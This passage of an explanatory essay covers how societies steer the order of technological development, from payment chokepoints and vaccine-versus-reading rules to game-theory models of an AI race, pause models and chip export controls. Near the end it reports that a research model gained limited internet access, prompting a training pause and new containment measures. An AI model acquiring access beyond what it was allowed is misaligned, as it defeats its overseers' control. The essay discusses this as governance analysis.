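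American law restricts online gambling through a single point of enforcement. A 2006 act stopped banks and credit card companies from processing payments to gambling sites, without outlawing the gambling itself. Sandberg credits the act with preventing the growth of an online market aimed at Americans, though some people got round it. Parson thinks research is relatively easy to control for a similar reason, because public agencies pay for so much of it and the scientists know one another. But concentrated control is dangerous when the person in charge is wrong, as when Milton Shaw, who had the power to redirect American reactor research, chose the breeder reactor.

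A favorable condition can also make up for an unfavorable one. Nuclear weapons could be restricted even though many governments wanted them, because the equipment was hard to make and two superpowers were willing to enforce the rules. Since the conditions often occur together, nobody can tell from these cases how much each one contributed.

### When a technical fix is likely to work

Funding research into protection is useful only if the research can produce something that protects people. In 2008 Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed three rules for judging whether it can. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* explains the rules by comparing vaccination with teaching children to read.

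*The technology itself must do most of what is needed to solve the problem.* A vaccine directly protects the person who receives it, so it can succeed even in a badly run health system, but the success of a reading method depends on the teacher, the child, the school and the home.

*People must be able to judge the effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria.* Doctors, parents, insurers and governments can cooperate on vaccination because they can see whether people still get the disease. By contrast, people have argued for a century about which way of teaching reading works best.

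*There must already be a standard technical core that research can improve.* Vaccine researchers have had one for more than two centuries. When there is none, Sarewitz says, funders should describe their programme as a long-term exploration with a significant chance of failure.

The rules fit the contrast between Covid-19 and HIV well. Either vaccine would have had an obvious, easily measured effect, but in 2020 researchers already had a way of making coronavirus vaccines, whereas HIV researchers still lack a design that works. The rules are less reliable for predicting which large programmes will succeed. Sarewitz and Nelson themselves favoured capturing carbon dioxide from the air over developing low-emission energy, according to Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*. Since then solar power has become one of the cheapest sources of electricity, while air capture still removes a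 negligible share of emissions. The third rule might have favoured solar power instead, because solar panels had a standard core to improve.

Sarewitz has also warned against expecting other technologies to behave like vaccines, which he calls "an exception, not an exemplar" in *The Vaccine Exception*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. A vaccine takes a few seconds to give and protects someone within weeks, whereas the benefit of a mask depends on its material, its fit, and where and how people wear it. Much of the best evidence that money can make protective technologies arrive sooner comes from vaccines, so this difference seriously limits what sponsors of other technologies can learn from it.

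### Technologies with many uses

Speeding up protective technologies and slowing harmful ones requires telling them apart. This is hard with the internet, encryption or gene editing, because the harm depends on how people later use them. Parson points out that control then has to move from the technology to its users, who are numerous and often have a right to be left alone. Protective technologies can also be misused. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists surveillance among the technologies that might prevent catastrophic misuse of AI, and raises the question of how to design it so that governments would not abuse it.

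Broad names for technologies can make it even harder to separate dangerous work from harmless work. Parson observes that "synthetic biology", "nanotechnology" and "artificial intelligence" each cover many different activities with different risks. A rule defined by one of these names will restrict harmless work and miss some of the dangerous work, and researchers can avoid it by slightly changing their methods, as they did with clumsy attempts to ban cloning.

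Asking a narrower question can make agreement easier. People who disagree about whether gene synthesis is good for the world may still agree that companies selling DNA should check whether a customer has ordered part of a dangerous virus. Sandberg recommends research on better screening for this reason. He thinks people often disagree about a technology's consequences but less often about what would make it safer.

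Another proposal avoids sorting. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that permanently faster science makes the world safer on balance, provided that only small groups use technology to attack. Turning a discovery into a working technology takes money and people, so large organisations can usually build defences before small groups can build weapons. Suppose large organisations can exploit a discovery after 5 years and small groups after 20. If the stock of discoveries grows by 3 percent a year, defenders can use about 1.6 times as many as attackers, and at 6 percent a year about 2.4 times as many.

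The conclusion depends almost entirely on who attacks. The largest known biological weapons programme belonged to a superpower, not a small group. Cheaper equipment would also shorten the attackers' delay, and if that delay fell to 5 years, the defenders would lose their advantage at any rate of growth.

### The case against steering

Some critics think nobody can predict well enough to choose an order. Genus and Stirling, who are sympathetic to Collingridge, stress that he distrusted experts as well as forecasts. Governments and large firms commission much of this expertise, which he thought tended to be too optimistic and too narrowly technical. On this view, a central plan for safer technology would mostly protect the technologies its planners favoured. The American breeder programme is a good example.

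Others think the interests are too strong. Parson describes an argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that nobody knows exactly how many fish people can safely catch, and that political pressure turns every uncertainty into permission to catch more. Collingridge thought competition between firms or states had a similar effect, because rivals put their effort into improving the same technology and stop looking at alternatives. Dafoe's argument about military and economic competition goes further and implies that societies that hold back may not survive to benefit from doing so.

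Parson accepts that these tensions are real but denies that they make control hopeless. Rich countries did clean up their cars, though they began only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road. The arguments for protection became easier to win as the harm grew and engineers showed that controls were affordable. He acknowledges that this counts as success only if the environment can withstand a late start.

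Sandberg would deal with the problem of interests by adding funding rather than cutting it. Scientists resist cuts to their field but welcome new grants, so a programme that funds protective research meets less opposition. He concedes that this fails when the people involved see any gain for one side as a loss for the other. The critics' case is strongest against long-range plans that threaten powerful industries, and much weaker against funding safety trials for a vaccine that already protects monkeys.

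### What this implies for artificial intelligence

Sandbrink and colleagues suggest that their approach could help with AI, but claim only that anticipating a technology's effects and changing its timing are both "sometimes viable". Sandberg thinks AI is too desirable for people to give up, so the most plausible plan is to find reliable ways of making it safe before it becomes very powerful. He doubts that isolating a capable system would be enough, because many of its most valuable uses require it to interact with the outside world.

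Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists features that seem to have helped individual countries or organisations give up a technology: long and uncertain development with nothing to sell along the way, control by a single institution, and public dislike. Maas found these features weak or absent in AI, along with many of those that made joint bans on weapons possible. He still wants lawyers to study restraint as a backup, partly because investment in different hardware might redirect the field.

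The first two features are even weaker now, since several companies sell each new generation of models. Public dislike has grown in at least one respect. Political Wire reported that American voters opposed data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject in November 2026, though opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water and pollution.

Grace is more hopeful, because she thinks economic pressure is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. She also questions whether countries developing AI are really in an arms race. In one of her game-theory models, two countries each decide whether to build it. A country that builds loses 1 point. If either builds, there is a 50 percent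 chance that both lose everything, scored as −10 points each. If they survive, a country that built alone takes 10 points from the other.

| A country's expected payoff | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 0 | −10 |
| It builds | −1 | −6 |

With these payoffs, each country does best to build if the risk of disaster is below 45 percent, and to hold back if it is above 90 percent, whatever its rival does. Between those levels, each does best by copying the other, so both could hold back if they trusted each other. Grace reports that the median AI researcher in surveys put the chance of human extinction at 5 to 10 percent, which looks like an ordinary race where both countries build. But the game treats extinction as no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction counts as at least about twelve times as bad as losing, then even at a 7 percent risk, holding back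 is the best reply to a rival who also holds back. Each country would still build if it expected the other to, so each would need some way to check that the other was holding back.

Slowing down can also backfire if safety research is unproductive. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a mathematical model to compare rules for pacing AI. When safety research is a quarter as productive as the model's main estimate, a ceiling on risk raises the probability of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points, while a pause during which safety research continues lowers it by 20.5 points. The ceiling raises the total risk because developers spend longer in a dangerous period. For example, a 2 percent monthly risk produces a total risk of 33 percent over 20 months, but a 1 percent monthly risk produces 45 percent over 60 months.

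The pauses so far have lasted weeks. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Axios had reported a two-week pause in some of its training that August. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These containment measures, like those the biologists adopted at Asilomar, suggest that a short pause to solve a specific problem can be useful. But OpenAI decided only for itself, and eleven days is very little time to research how to make a powerful system trustworthy.

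Export controls target the most visible equipment used in AI. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster reports. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to such computing power.

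Such a delay could be substantial, but the controls mainly affect which country gets a capability first, as fission secrecy did. Chinese companies can also learn from American models' outputs, which are much harder to stop at a border than chips. The controls would only change the order in which dangerous and protective capabilities arrive if somebody used the extra time to finish the protective ones.
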